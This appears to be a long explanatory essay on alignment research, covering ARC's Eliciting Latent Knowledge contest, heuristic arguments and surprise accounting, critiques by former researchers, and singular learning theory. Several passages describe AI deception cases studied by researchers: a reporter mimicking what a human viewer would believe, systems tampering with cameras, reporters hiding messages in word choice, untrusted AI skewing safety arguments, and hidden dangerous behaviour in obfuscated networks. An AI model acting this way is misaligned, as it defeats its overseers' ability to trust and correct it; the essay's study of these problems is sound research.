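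Two very different reporters would do equally well under the obvious training approach, which uses easy cases where people are sure of the answer. A direct translator translates what the system has inferred about the diamond into human terms, while a human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe. They give the same answers throughout training and differ only when a plan fools the viewer. This is a version of the problem of rare inputs, because people can't correctly label the cases that would distinguish the two reporters.

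Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a solution as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a world in which it produces a bad reporter. The builder can ask for more detail and try to show that the world is inconsistent. To win, the breaker has to argue that the model understood the question, gave an unambiguously wrong answer and knew better. The world doesn't have to be likely. In their standard example, the system reasons entirely by calculating probabilities in one large network of variables. Real systems are messier, but nothing in logic or physics rules out such a system, so a training method must work there too.

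They have no formal definition of "knowledge", and say that until somebody solves the problem "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". They argue that this does little harm for now, because existing proposals fail too clearly for the definition to matter much.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to take the builder's role. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any training strategy that survived every counterexample on ARC's list, meaning the breaker would need a new one to defeat it. An entry could earn $50,000 if it was new to ARC and was either promising enough or breakable only with a new idea. ARC could add counterexamples during the contest, and later entries had to handle those too.

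*ELK First Round Contest Winners*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports $70,000 in awards from the first 30 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals by the end. ARC gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, so about one proposal in six won a prize, and none won $50,000. It also gave 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, which brought the total to $274,000.

Sam Marks received $20,000 in the first round, and ARC lists him under proposals that require the reporter to be continuous. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the untouched room. A viewer would notice the screen if it went up slowly, but not if it went up between two frames. The human simulator's answer can therefore switch from "stolen" to "safe" between two almost identical robberies, while the direct translator's answer stays "stolen". This suggests penalizing reporters whose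 answers jump when the system's internal state barely changes. ARC's counterexample was a system that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" is a small change to a sentence but can reverse its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would have to jump too.

Another group of entries rewarded the reporter for being useful to a second AI system. *ELK contest submission*, by Victoria Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, won a prize for a design in which the second system has to rely on the reporter's answers to make predictions. They hoped that a human simulator would lose too much information for those predictions to be good. Simpler entries in this group failed because a reporter could hide messages in its choice of words. ARC thought a reporter could essentially always find a way to do this, so it gave those entries only honourable mentions. Some entrants closed that loophole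 by limiting the possible answers and checking them for consistency. ARC could defeat their proposals only by imagining a reporter that hides messages in consistent but invented facts, for instance about the far side of the moon. It considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded them prizes.

The difference between $1,000 and at least $5,000 could therefore depend on how much ARC thought it was assuming. Entrants could not always predict ARC's decisions. In the discussion of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one entrant posted two rough ideas that ARC thought its existing counterexamples already addressed, and asked why they didn't qualify. ARC admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest.

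Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had also considered, and the extent of the overlap surprised ARC. This suggests that outsiders can learn the method, which mattered because the contest was mostly meant to find people ARC might hire, as its board member Holden Karnofsky explained in *Consider trying the ELK contest*. The overlap is less encouraging as a sign of progress on ELK. Christiano had put the chance of solving ELK in the worst case at perhaps 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent.

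### How plausible a failure has to be

A commenter on Christiano's original post described a ladder of five standards. Researchers might accept an alignment scheme when:

1. they can tell a story about how it works (naive alignment);
2. they have tried hard to think of ways it could fail, and failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome (typical-case alignment);
3. they have tried hard and can't think of a plausible failure (worst-case alignment);
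4. they have tried hard and can't think of any failure that is logically and physically possible (ordinary paranoia);
5. they can also write out an argument that the scheme won't fail, from concrete premises that each seem very likely (security mindset).

The same commenter noted that worst-case alignment becomes ordinary paranoia if "plausible" is defined loosely, and typical-case alignment if it is defined strictly. Christiano saw no need for a firm line between worst-case alignment and paranoia. He thought the best remaining failure story should become less plausible as the work continues, until it is obviously not worth worrying about. He saw a written argument for safety as a more distant stopping point for the same work, and expected experiments to replace more of the theory as researchers approached that point.

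Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who liked the general approach, asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is good enough to make him look for a new algorithm. People had objected early on that iterated amplification would struggle with tasks like translation if the human helpers knew only one of the languages. Shah saw the later story about off-screen events as mostly a clearer and more general version of that objection, so he wondered what had changed. Christiano answered that he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible". He doubted he had ever been unable to tell a failure story about amplification.

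But he also recalled discussing the translation example in about 2016, and until mid-2017 he still thought something like amplification might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he had decided it needed more fundamental additions. He attributed the delay partly to his move into applied work and partly to not yet having a clear idea of what safety required. Although he set a low bar for failure stories, he evidently still had to judge how much each one should change his mind about the method.

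A comment drafted for the *Alignment Newsletter* raised the more basic problem that nobody can fully control what patterns of thought an algorithm learns or how they will behave in new circumstances, so this worry alone could apparently defeat every proposal. Christiano replied that a failure story has to end with something bad happening, and that it is plausible only if there is a plausible way to fill in the details. He would first ask what kind of model could do well in training and still kill people later, then try to refute the story by finding another model that training would favour.

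The critic tried again with a template in which the designers overlook some circumstance, the model learns a rule that works everywhere except there, and the circumstance then arises. Christiano said he starts from the same place, but then wants to know how that rule and that circumstance lead to people's deaths. Nobody can specify a model's billion parameters one by one, so he adds detail a limited number of times and then accepts that the story seems plausible enough. He agreed that this takes discretion. The critic still didn't think he could reproduce Christiano's judgments.

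Another commenter offered a story against every competitive scheme that depends on helper models. Perhaps no model is both capable enough to help and simple enough for people to check unaided. The developers would then at some point train a dangerous helper with no way to catch it. This story is more specific than a general worry about the unknown, but it lacks an account of how the helper would do harm, which Christiano's test would require.

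Years of searching without finding a story in which a method fails are good evidence for the method only if the people searching can imagine the kinds of failure that matter. Suppose researchers think a new method is 80 per cent likely to have a serious flaw, and that each year of searching has a 60 per cent chance of finding a flaw if there is one. After three years without success, the chance of a flaw falls to about 20 per cent. But if nobody would ever think of a quarter of such flaws, the chance is still about 54 per cent, and further searching can never bring it below 50 per cent. Christiano leaves room for experiments partly because they may turn up failures that nobody anticipated.

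Ben Pace, who called the post his favourite by Christiano in a LessWrong review, thought its standards for a plausible failure story and a sufficiently precise algorithm were "judgment calls". Christiano compares this stage to early cryptography, before researchers had formal definitions, and expects the vagueness to make traditional theorists harder to recruit. The vagueness also makes disputes harder to settle. Outsiders could find and repair the error in the debate theorem because the statement was precise. A builder can defeat a failure story by finding a contradiction in it, as happened with the simulated atoms, but if there is no contradiction, the two sides may disagree about what is plausible. The Alignment Research Center later released a paper on formalizing the presumption of independence, a problem it described as central to its approach to ELK.

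## The case for formal heuristic arguments

The weight of a failure story depends on how plausible its readers find it, and ARC would like a firmer standard. It doubts that anyone will ever prove the important facts about a large neural network. But mathematicians often estimate quantities they can prove almost nothing about, and they largely agree on which estimates to believe. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, suggest that this reasoning follows rules that someone could write down precisely enough for a computer to apply.

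The central rule is the presumption of independence. If you know how likely two events are but nothing about how they are related, you estimate the chance of both by multiplying their probabilities, and you keep that estimate until somebody points out a connection. A heuristic argument, in ARC's sense, is a deduction that fills its gaps with default assumptions like this one. The mathematician Terence Tao had stated the rule in almost the same form in 2012. Christiano and colleagues wanted a formal version that also works when people know something, but not everything, about how two quantities are related.

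### Twin primes below a million

Their main example is the twin primes. How many pairs, such as 11 and 13, are there below a million?

Around a large number *x*, about one number in ln *x* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of a million is about 13.8. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" are independent, the number of pairs up to *N* should be about

> *N* / ln² *N* = 1,000,000 / 190.9 ≈ 5,239.

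The true count is 8,169, so this first guess is more than a third too low.

Part of the shortfall comes from treating the two events as independent. A prime above 2 is odd, so *x* + 2 is odd as well, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number and doubles the estimate. For neither number to be a multiple of 3, *x* has to leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. This happens a third of the time, while independence would give 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, so the estimate has to be multiplied by 3/4. The same calculation gives factors of 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7. The product of the factors for all primes is about 1.32, which raises the estimate to 6,917.

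The rest of the shortfall comes from using one density for every number up to a million, although smaller numbers are prime more often. Integrating 1/ln² *x* from 2 to a million gives 6,247 instead of 5,239. Multiplying by 1.32 gives 8,248, which is within one per cent of the true count. Nobody has proved that the formula stays this accurate, or even that there are infinitely many of these pairs.

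The same argument again predicts 5,239 pairs of primes *x* and *x* + 1 below a million, and it gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many, although 2 and 3 are the only such pair. One of *x* and *x* + 1 is always even, so the correction for divisibility by 2, which doubled the estimate for twin primes, multiplies this one by zero.

Christiano and colleagues argue that a heuristic argument's probability of 1 can be badly wrong because such probabilities cover only chance. An example of chance variation is that the corrected formula gives an expected count of about 1.6 twin prime pairs between 10,000 and 10,100, and there are four. The probabilities don't cover the possibility that somebody will notice a connection that changes the whole calculation. That possibility would be the main worry for anyone deciding whether to switch on a powerful AI system.

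Fermat's Last Theorem is a less obvious example. It says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is above 2. For *n* = 3, the presumption of independence predicts about three solutions among numbers up to a million, but there are none. The chance of that happening by luck is about 5 per cent. But any solution would generate an endless family of larger ones, and careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. With no small solutions there can't be any at all, so the estimated probability that a solution exists drops from 1 to 0. This argument was much easier to find than a general proof of Fermat's theorem, though it wasn't trivial.

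The heuristic is sometimes more accurate than a great mathematician's conjecture. In 1769 Euler conjectured that *a*⁴ + *b*⁴ + *c*⁴ = *d*⁴ has no positive integer solutions. The presumption of independence predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies found one in 1988, and the smallest has *d* = 422,481.

To estimate how widely the method applies, Christiano and colleagues sampled from the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures, and that an expert could do so for more than 90 per cent. They caution against taking these figures too seriously, because without formal rules they couldn't guard against their own bias or check how often equally convincing arguments support false conclusions. The *x* and *x* + 1 argument shows why the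 second check matters. Number theory is also a favourable place to test the method, because generations of mathematicians have already looked for the hidden connections.

### A verifier and an estimator

Formal proof became a subject in its own right once logicians had defined what it means to check one. Christiano and colleagues want an equivalent definition for heuristic arguments. Both the proof verifier and their proposed heuristic estimator are efficient programs:

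| | Proof verifier | Heuristic estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A statement and a purported proof | A statement or quantity, and any number of arguments |
| Output | True, false or no verdict | A best guess |
| With no argument | No verdict | A default guess |
| After one valid argument | The question is closed | The guess may change again |

An estimator has to accept several arguments at once because none of them is final. If Alice gives a reason to expect more twin primes and Bob gives a reason to expect fewer, the estimator should combine the two.

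Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have:

1. **Constants.** The estimate of 7 is 7, whatever arguments come with it.
2. **Linearity.** The estimate of 2*X* + 3*Y* is twice the estimate of *X* plus three times the estimate of *Y*.
3. **Respect for proofs.** If somebody proves that *X* is at least 0, they can turn the proof into an argument that keeps the estimate of *X* at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
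4. **Irrelevant arguments.** An argument that has nothing to do with *X* leaves the estimate of *X* alone.
5. **Repetition and order.** Giving the same arguments twice, or in a different order, makes no difference.
6. **Presumption of independence.** If no argument gives a reason to connect *X* and *Y*, the estimate of *XY* is the estimate of *X* times the estimate of *Y*.

The fourth and sixth are still informal, since nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "a reason to connect".

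Simple estimators quickly fail even these modest-sounding requirements. One candidate returns the midpoint between the highest proved lower bound and the lowest proved upper bound for a quantity. Let *A* and *B* each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. There are four combinations, and the chance of each should be a quarter. The midpoint rule gives each a half, so the estimates sum to 2, which violates linearity because exactly one of the four must occur.

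A more serious candidate tracks correlations. Suppose three events each have a 30 per cent chance, and an argument shows that no two of them ever happen together. If the events were independent, the chance of all three happening would be 2.7 per cent. One natural rule corrects this figure for each pair's correlation and assumes no further three-way connection. Each of the three corrections subtracts 2.7 percentage points, which gives −5.4 per cent. The best estimator that Christiano and colleagues could construct makes corrections like these, but they reject it because it often gives probabilities below 0 or above 1.

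They knew of no estimator with all six properties. Much of the difficulty is in combining partial information, as with the three events. An estimator must also resist bad arguments. Mathematicians sometimes replace the primes with a random set of numbers of the same density and ask what would be true of that set, which works for some questions. But a clever arguer who may impose any true property of the primes on the random set can choose properties that lead to almost any conclusion. Mathematicians avoid this by using good judgment, which ARC would like to replace with a rule.

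### Good arguments that mislead

No estimator can guarantee that every valid argument will bring its estimate closer to the truth. Suppose *A*, *B* and *C* are each +1 or −1. With no further information, the estimate of their sum is 0. If someone then proves that *A* is +1, the estimate rises to 1. But if *B* and *C* are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

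This happens with Fermat's equation too. For *n* = 4, the first estimate of the chance of a solution is 2.8 per cent. Checking one small case lowers it to 2.3 per cent, and a connection between solutions of different sizes lowers it to 1.4 per cent. Two further corrections, both sound, raise it to 1.7 and then 2.2 per cent, which is the wrong direction because the equation has no solutions.

Someone who chooses which true facts to give a heuristic estimator can usually skew its estimate. Evaluating a heuristic argument therefore requires asking who searched for the facts and what they left out, whereas a valid proof is equally good whoever supplies it. This is a serious weakness if an untrusted AI system supplies the arguments about its own safety.

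### Why estimate at all?

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives a good reason to prefer estimates to proofs despite these problems. A proof about a network has to put a worst-case bound on every way its parts might interact, including interactions that have no real effect on the behaviour in question. In a large network, these bounds add up until the guarantee is very weak. On a tiny network that picks the largest of several numbers, ARC's estimates came much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved bounds did.

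More generally, it is hard to prove that a pattern is absent. Mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, because there is no known reason for any digit to be more common than the others, but nobody has proved it. A heuristic estimator would start with an estimate of one tenth and revise it only if given an argument for a different value.

Testing is unlikely to detect very rare events. Suppose a network does something dangerous only when 40 internal conditions hold together, and each holds for half of all inputs. A million random tests would almost certainly find nothing. If the conditions seem unrelated, the presumption of independence gives an estimate of one dangerous input in about 1.1 trillion, or one every three years for a system that answers a billion requests a day. If someone then shows that two of the conditions nearly always agree, the estimate roughly doubles.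 ARC hopes to do this kind of calculation for real networks, where nobody yet knows what the conditions are.

### Surprise accounting

ARC also wants explanations, because an explanation of why a network behaves well might reveal when it would stop doing so. It scores explanations with surprise accounting. The score is the surprise that remains in a fact once you have the explanation, plus the surprise of any lucky details the explanation relies on, and lower is better. Surprise is measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of calling a fair coin toss correctly.

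ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. Its two halves read the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without some explanation, this would be about as unlikely as correctly calling 256 coin tosses in a row.

| What somebody has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
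|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates are also swapped between the halves | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE now carries only about 0.415 bits of surprise. Specifying that the gate is an OR takes one bit, because it could have been an AND.

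The NOT gates follow a pattern across 15 pairs of matching connections, which takes 15 more bits to describe. The pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree, so the chance of TRUE rises to about 78 per cent. This improvement barely justifies the extra bits. Every AND in one half also matches an OR in the other, which takes another 7 bits to describe. Together, the two patterns show that each half is the exact negation of the other, so one of them must always be true and the explanation is complete.

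The circuit's designer had chosen one half at random and copied its negation, so there was no further pattern to find. In this case the best explanation is also a proof. For a function designed to scramble its input, the best explanation might be that the output looks random, and the score would allow for that. It would also allow a list of memorized facts if a network really had memorized them and no shorter explanation existed.

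The score depends on how one counts the lucky details in an explanation. Counting them is easy in a circuit, where each gate has two possible types. Christiano and colleagues had no method for counting them in an arbitrary argument and used the argument's length as a rough substitute.

### No coincidences

ARC expects explanations to exist because it relies on what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle: if something looks extremely unlikely but happens anyway, there is a reason for it.

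Christiano and colleagues give an example from 1853, when Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 on division by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Of the odd primes below 100, 13 leave a remainder of 3 and 11 leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians took many decades to explain this. Roughly, the primes and their powers together ought to split evenly between the two remainders, but the square of an odd prime always leaves a remainder of 1, so the primes themselves have to leave a remainder of 3 more often.

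Something similar happened with one of their own estimates, for the total weight of all round trips through a network of weighted links. It combined two arguments, one about the links out of each point and one about the links in. On some networks the result was much worse than a crude guess. They found that their method sometimes drew the same link twice, which invalidated both arguments. Allowing for this usually improved the estimate considerably. They believe that mathematicians have explained a clear majority of well-studied regularities in this informal way, and could explain most of the rest with months or years of effort.

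This is hard to test while nobody can say exactly what an explanation is. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* therefore states a version precise enough to prove or refute. It concerns reversible circuits, which never turn two different inputs into the same output. A circuit that turns 30 bits into 30 bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. A random output ends that way one time in 1,024, so about a thousand of those inputs should give an output that also ends in ten zeros. If none does, that is a coincidence with a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>445</sup>.

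ARC conjectures that a fast program could check circuits for this strange property with the help of a short hint. Every circuit with the property would have some hint that makes the program accept it, but for 99 per cent of random circuits, no hint would work. This standard is weaker than proof, since the program may accept a few circuits that lack the property.

Ordinary coincidences don't count against the principle. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, points out that ten bits are enough to describe about a thousand possibilities, and if each has a 1 per cent chance, about ten will come true for no reason. He also says that if random circuits turned out to have the strange property fairly often, the property would no longer be an outrageous coincidence, and ARC would have to give up the conjecture.

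One awkward case for ARC's principle is the Hadamard conjecture, the conjecture that for every multiple of four there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but people at ARC looked for a simple heuristic reason and couldn't find one. The principle implies that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed the reason.

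### Matching what sampling can do

By 2026 ARC had moved from a general language for heuristic arguments towards narrower problems about particular kinds of computation. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Mike Winer, ARC, 2026) describes the matching sampling principle that now guides this work. In its average-case form, the principle is that for any type of network or other computation, there is a "mechanistic" way to estimate behaviour that does at least as well as running random examples, on average over random members of that type. A mechanistic estimate is based on the description of the computation, without assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

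Winer illustrates the difference with the problem of finding the average of the Liouville function, λ, over the numbers up to 2<sup>30</sup> (about 1.07 billion). The function is +1 for numbers with an even count of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 for the rest. For example, λ(12) is −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors.

Suppose one factors 1,000 of the numbers, chosen at random, and finds that 530 have an even number of prime factors (+1) and 470 have an odd number (-1). A sampler estimates the average as 60/1,000, or 0.06. A mechanistic estimator presumes that the values are +1 half the time and unrelated to one another. Under that presumption, the 1,000 known values provide no evidence about the rest, so it estimates that the rest sum to zero and that the overall average is 60/2<sup>30</sup>, or about 0.00000006.

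If the values behave like independent coin tosses, the true average will typically be within a few hundred-thousandths of zero. The sampler's typical error is about 0.03, so the mechanistic estimate is around a thousand times more accurate. But if 70 per cent of the values were +1 for some unnoticed reason, sampling would reveal this immediately, while the mechanistic estimate would stay near zero until somebody supplied the reason. Mathematicians can now prove the half-and-half assumption, but not the independence assumption. ARC claims that if independence failed, some argument would explain the failure and correct the estimate.

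ARC has some support for the principle on random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling on several of these problems, including counting the solutions of random logical formulas, and ARC has another method for simple neural networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure, and the estimator needs information about that structure.

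Winer acknowledges that much is still missing. He has no clear definition of "mechanistic". ARC has no good way of writing down the structure in a network, and doesn't fully understand what an estimator should do with that structure. It doesn't yet have even one non-trivial example that it understands completely, and he says it would be "a huge red flag" if it kept failing to find one. Its researchers have spent little time on networks that learn from real data, and even less on what an AI system should be aligned to. They had also hoped to detect when a system does well for the wrong reasons, for instance by tampering with the cameras in ARC's diamond example. Winer can't say how this would work, and he doesn't think his colleagues can either.

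### Programs that nobody can read

Cryptography presents a more specific obstacle. Most cryptographers believe that programs can be scrambled so that, if two programs of the same size behave identically, no efficient observer can tell which one a scrambled version came from. Christiano and colleagues show that, if this is true, someone could scramble two circuits, one that always outputs 1 and one that outputs 1 except on a single hidden input, so that no efficient method of inspection would tell them apart.

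A finished network might contain a dangerous response hidden in the same way. Its behaviour would have a reason, as the no-coincidence principle requires, but nobody could find it.

ARC's answer is to watch the network being trained. Training changes the weights in many small steps, and ARC plans to record each new piece of structure as it forms. This is meant to avoid having to find the structure afterward, much as someone who watches a message being encrypted does not need to break the code. An estimator would use the record as advice to calculate how likely the system is to cause a catastrophe, and developers would train the system to reduce that probability.

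This would require developers to build in the monitoring from the beginning. A company that had already trained its base model and planned only to adjust it might have to start again. A company can already save every step of training, but a complete record is not an explanation, and ARC lacks a way to turn those steps into advice.

### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked on theory at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of the plan. He then wrote three posts about the plan's obstacles, which ARC recommended to its readers. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, he recalls that outsiders usually took only minutes to reach questions he couldn't answer, such as what sort of object a heuristic argument is and what it means for one to explain a behaviour.

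Matolcsi worried most about brute facts. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. The reason for that pattern lies in American history, so an explanation of the network has to take the pattern as given. But an explanation that also took as given "this model behaves well whenever we ask it to" would be worthless for safety, and when Matolcsi left, ARC had no rule for telling the two cases apart.

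He also feared that an automated search for explanations would focus on the wrong things. A model might represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing that gravity explains both. A search that rewarded deeper explanations could use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the network that produces plans to deceive people.

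ARC replied in 2026, in the comments on his post, that it now aims to explain everything that is purely computational. In 2025 it had expected to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Under the new aim, it should be possible to calculate from a chess program's weights how much losing the queen reduces the program's chances against a given opponent. Only facts about the data may remain unexplained, and ARC prefers simple ones, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so no sensible learning method would adopt it as a fact about the world.

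ARC has also dropped its plan to ration effort among behaviours. It now wants a single explanation, roughly the size of the network, that covers all the structure the network has learned. The estimator would handle details with no structure, and could analyse them in more detail with more computing time.

This seems a real improvement on the position Matolcsi criticized. If ARC can't explain a network that plays chess, it can no longer say that the missing part was a brute fact. But the new target is far more ambitious, and nobody has yet tested the line between data and computation on a system that learned from human text. Winer defends the line on the grounds that training may have shaped a model to fool us, while nobody has shaped the ordinary facts about what users ask. That is reasonable unless someone has tampered with the data, an exception he notes himself. Another ARC researcher,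 who had hoped to postpone the question, conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic use in alignment can avoid it.

Matolcsi also raised an objection about explanations that appeal to goals. We expect food in the shops because competent people want to put it there. Similarly, "a competent AI system wants the camera to show a diamond" explains the picture equally well whether the system guards the diamond or fakes the footage. In its reply, ARC discusses the related case of an AI system that builds another one to do the job. ARC agrees that there would be no guarantee about the second system, and says it would offer the first system the same alignment methods that it offers people.

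ARC's forecasts have been too optimistic before. When ARC still aimed to solve ELK this way, it wrote in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* that it expected significant progress within six months on both formalizing heuristic arguments and checking whether a behaviour occurs because of a particular explanation. By 2025, according to Matolcsi, the general formal language had become a low priority, and Winer can't yet describe a solution to the checking problem.

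Matolcsi puts the chance that the full plan will work at about zero. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director gives it about a 10 per cent chance of working before AI systems make the group's work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that explanations of neural networks exist, but more likely than not that finding one is much harder than training the network. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance that ARC will know within a year.

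## The case for physics-style estimates

ARC wants written rules for deciding when to believe an estimate, but physicists have relied on unproved estimates for centuries without such rules. They ask when an approximation should hold, how large its errors should be in those cases, and whether measurements agree with it.

The textbook formula for the period of a pendulum, for example, leaves out the width of the swing. If the pendulum swings 10 degrees to each side, the true period is about 0.2 per cent longer than the formula gives. At 90 degrees it is 18 per cent longer. Physicists still accept the formula as a valid result because it gives the correct leading term for small swings and they can calculate when the correction becomes too big to ignore.

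Mathematicians can prove all of that, but physicists don't insist on proof. As a magnet warms towards the temperature where it stops being magnetic, its magnetism shrinks as a power of the remaining temperature difference. In 1972 Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher worked out such powers for 4 − ε dimensions, where ε is a small number, and then set ε to 1 to reach three dimensions. For the simplest model of a magnet, including only the leading correction gives a power of 1/2 − 1/6, or about 0.333. No theorem justified treating 1 as a small number, but the estimate is close to the 0.326 found in simulations.

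Roberts and Yaida's textbook applies the same style to neural networks. Their small number is the ratio of a network's depth to its width, so they would expect corrections of the order of 1 per cent for a network with 10 layers of 1,000 neurons each.

Dmitry Vaintrob is one of the people bringing this style to alignment. He leads the learning theory team at PIRAMID, a research division that uses statistical physics to study the insides of networks. Principles of Intelligence's *Introducing PIRAMID* argues that alignment will need more than persuasive ad hoc explanations of what models do. In a post published alongside *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob recalls intelligent friends from his time in mathematics who rejected basic, experimentally confirmed physics because nobody had rigorously proved it. He sees a similar perfectionism in AI safety. Kosoy wants theorems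 because we may get only one attempt. Vaintrob replies that people almost never solve complex problems in one attempt, so we should work to avoid having only one.

Greenspan, a colleague of Vaintrob's, points out that high-energy physics and quantum gravity have different standards of evidence from physics as a whole. She likes string theory as a model for AI safety because physicists and mathematicians built a joint culture there, though she grants that this raised worries about the health of physics.

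### Vaintrob's change of mind about ARC

Vaintrob spent about three months at ARC and left thinking that its central idea was a mistake. Assumptions like independence often work in both number theory and statistics, but he saw no reason to expect one formal language to cover both. He argued that chemists and information theorists are both interested in DNA, yet this doesn't lead anyone to treat their fields as one subject.

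He changed his mind after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about the no-coincidence principle. Suppose a circuit has five output bits and never outputs 00000, although a random function with as many inputs almost certainly would. The last line of the circuit might always set one bit to 1, which anyone can prove by reading that line. One bit might depend on only three inputs and happen to be 1 for all eight combinations, a coincidence with a 1 in 256 chance. Or the circuit might output 00000 only if it finds a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, and the hypothesis is true. A full account of why circuits behave in surprising ways would therefore need both statistics and proofs.

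He still expects any fully general version of the principle to fail, because some reasons are encrypted and some truths have no proof. But he now thinks ARC has identified an interesting missing theory.

### The free energy formula

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is a good test of the physicists' standard because people want to apply its main theorem well beyond the conditions of the proof.

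The theory treats training as Bayesian updating. A learner gives some initial weight to every possible setting of a network's parameters, then multiplies each weight by how well that setting predicts the data. The free energy *F* of a region of settings is minus the natural logarithm of the region's total weight, so the learner prefers the region with the lowest *F*. When there are many samples,

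> *F* ≈ *nL* + *λ* ln *n*

- *n* is the number of training samples.
- *L* is the average loss per sample at the best setting in the region, where loss measures how badly the network predicts the data.
- *λ* is the learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the parameters have to be set to get close to that loss.

Suppose a network has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its loss exceeds the minimum by *a*² + *b*². The settings within ε of the minimum form a disc whose area is proportional to ε. If *b* doesn't affect the loss, the excess is *a*², and those settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. The learning coefficient *λ* is the power of ε, so it is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the strip. After *n* samples, the learner can hardly distinguish the best setting from others whose loss is within about 1/*n* of it. These settings take up a volume proportional to (1/*n*)<sup>λ</sup>,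 and the negative logarithm of (1/*n*)<sup>λ</sup> is *λ* ln *n*.

In an ordinary statistical model, where every parameter matters, *λ* is half the number of parameters. In a neural network, many changes to the parameters leave the output the same. In *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, Jesse Hoogland pictures the parameter settings with the lowest loss as a river along the floor of a valley. The more dimensions the river has, the fewer parameters effectively matter.

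One region, the accurate one, has a loss of 0.100 and a *λ* of 50. The other, the roomy one, has a slightly worse loss of 0.101 but a *λ* of only 10.

| Samples | *F*, accurate region | *F*, roomy region | The learner prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,576 | 10,215 | Roomy |
| 527,000 | 53,359 | 53,359 | Neither |
| 1,000,000 | 100,691 | 101,138 | Accurate |

The change is sudden. The odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the roomy region about 5,000 samples before the crossing, and 100 to 1 in favour of the accurate region about 5,000 samples after it. If the two regions correspond to different ways of solving a task, tests run before the change might be poor predictors of behaviour after it.

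The formula leaves out some smaller terms. If these differed by 10 between the regions, the crossing would move by about 11,000 samples, or 2 per cent, which is an acceptable error by a physicist's standards. The prediction is more sensitive to the losses. If the gap between them were 0.0011 instead of 0.001, the crossing would come at about 475,000 samples.

*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) compares AI to the steam engine, which also needed a scientific theory before engineers could prevent disasters.

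### A true theorem about a distant limit

Vaintrob accepts Watanabe's theorem that, for any fixed network, the formula is correct beyond some number of samples. But in the worst case, that number is exponential in some power of the number of parameters. If the power were a square root, a network with 10,000 parameters could need e<sup>100</sup> samples, or about 10<sup>43</sup>. He calls the argument that the theory is mathematically correct "true but boring" for realistic models.

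He also points out that the theorem needs the valleys to be exactly flat. Suppose the excess loss in the two-parameter example is *a*² + 0.00000001 *b*², with *b* between −1 and 1. Then *λ* is 1 in the limit of infinite data. But below about 100 million samples, the effect of *b* is too small to detect, and the network behaves as if *λ* were 1/2. The theorem gives the right answer for an amount of data that the learner may never have. An approximate model with *λ* = 1/2 would be more useful, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

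Vaintrob compares the theory to the harmonic oscillator, the idealized system behind the pendulum formula. It gives deep intuition about many systems that don't obey it exactly. He also admits that an exponential worst case is a weak objection on its own, because complex systems often settle down much sooner than the worst case allows. So he looks for cases where the formula's leading term is wrong.

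One is modular addition, or clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. Small networks trained on it can memorize the examples first and find the general rule much later. Vaintrob cites a paper that analyses this with mean-field theory, which treats each neuron's incoming weights as a random draw from a shared distribution. Experiments confirm its predictions. Each neuron adds a fixed amount to the leading term of the free energy, and no single singular point determines the total. In Watanabe's theory, *λ* must be a rational number, but the mean-field value comes from an integral and isn't rational.

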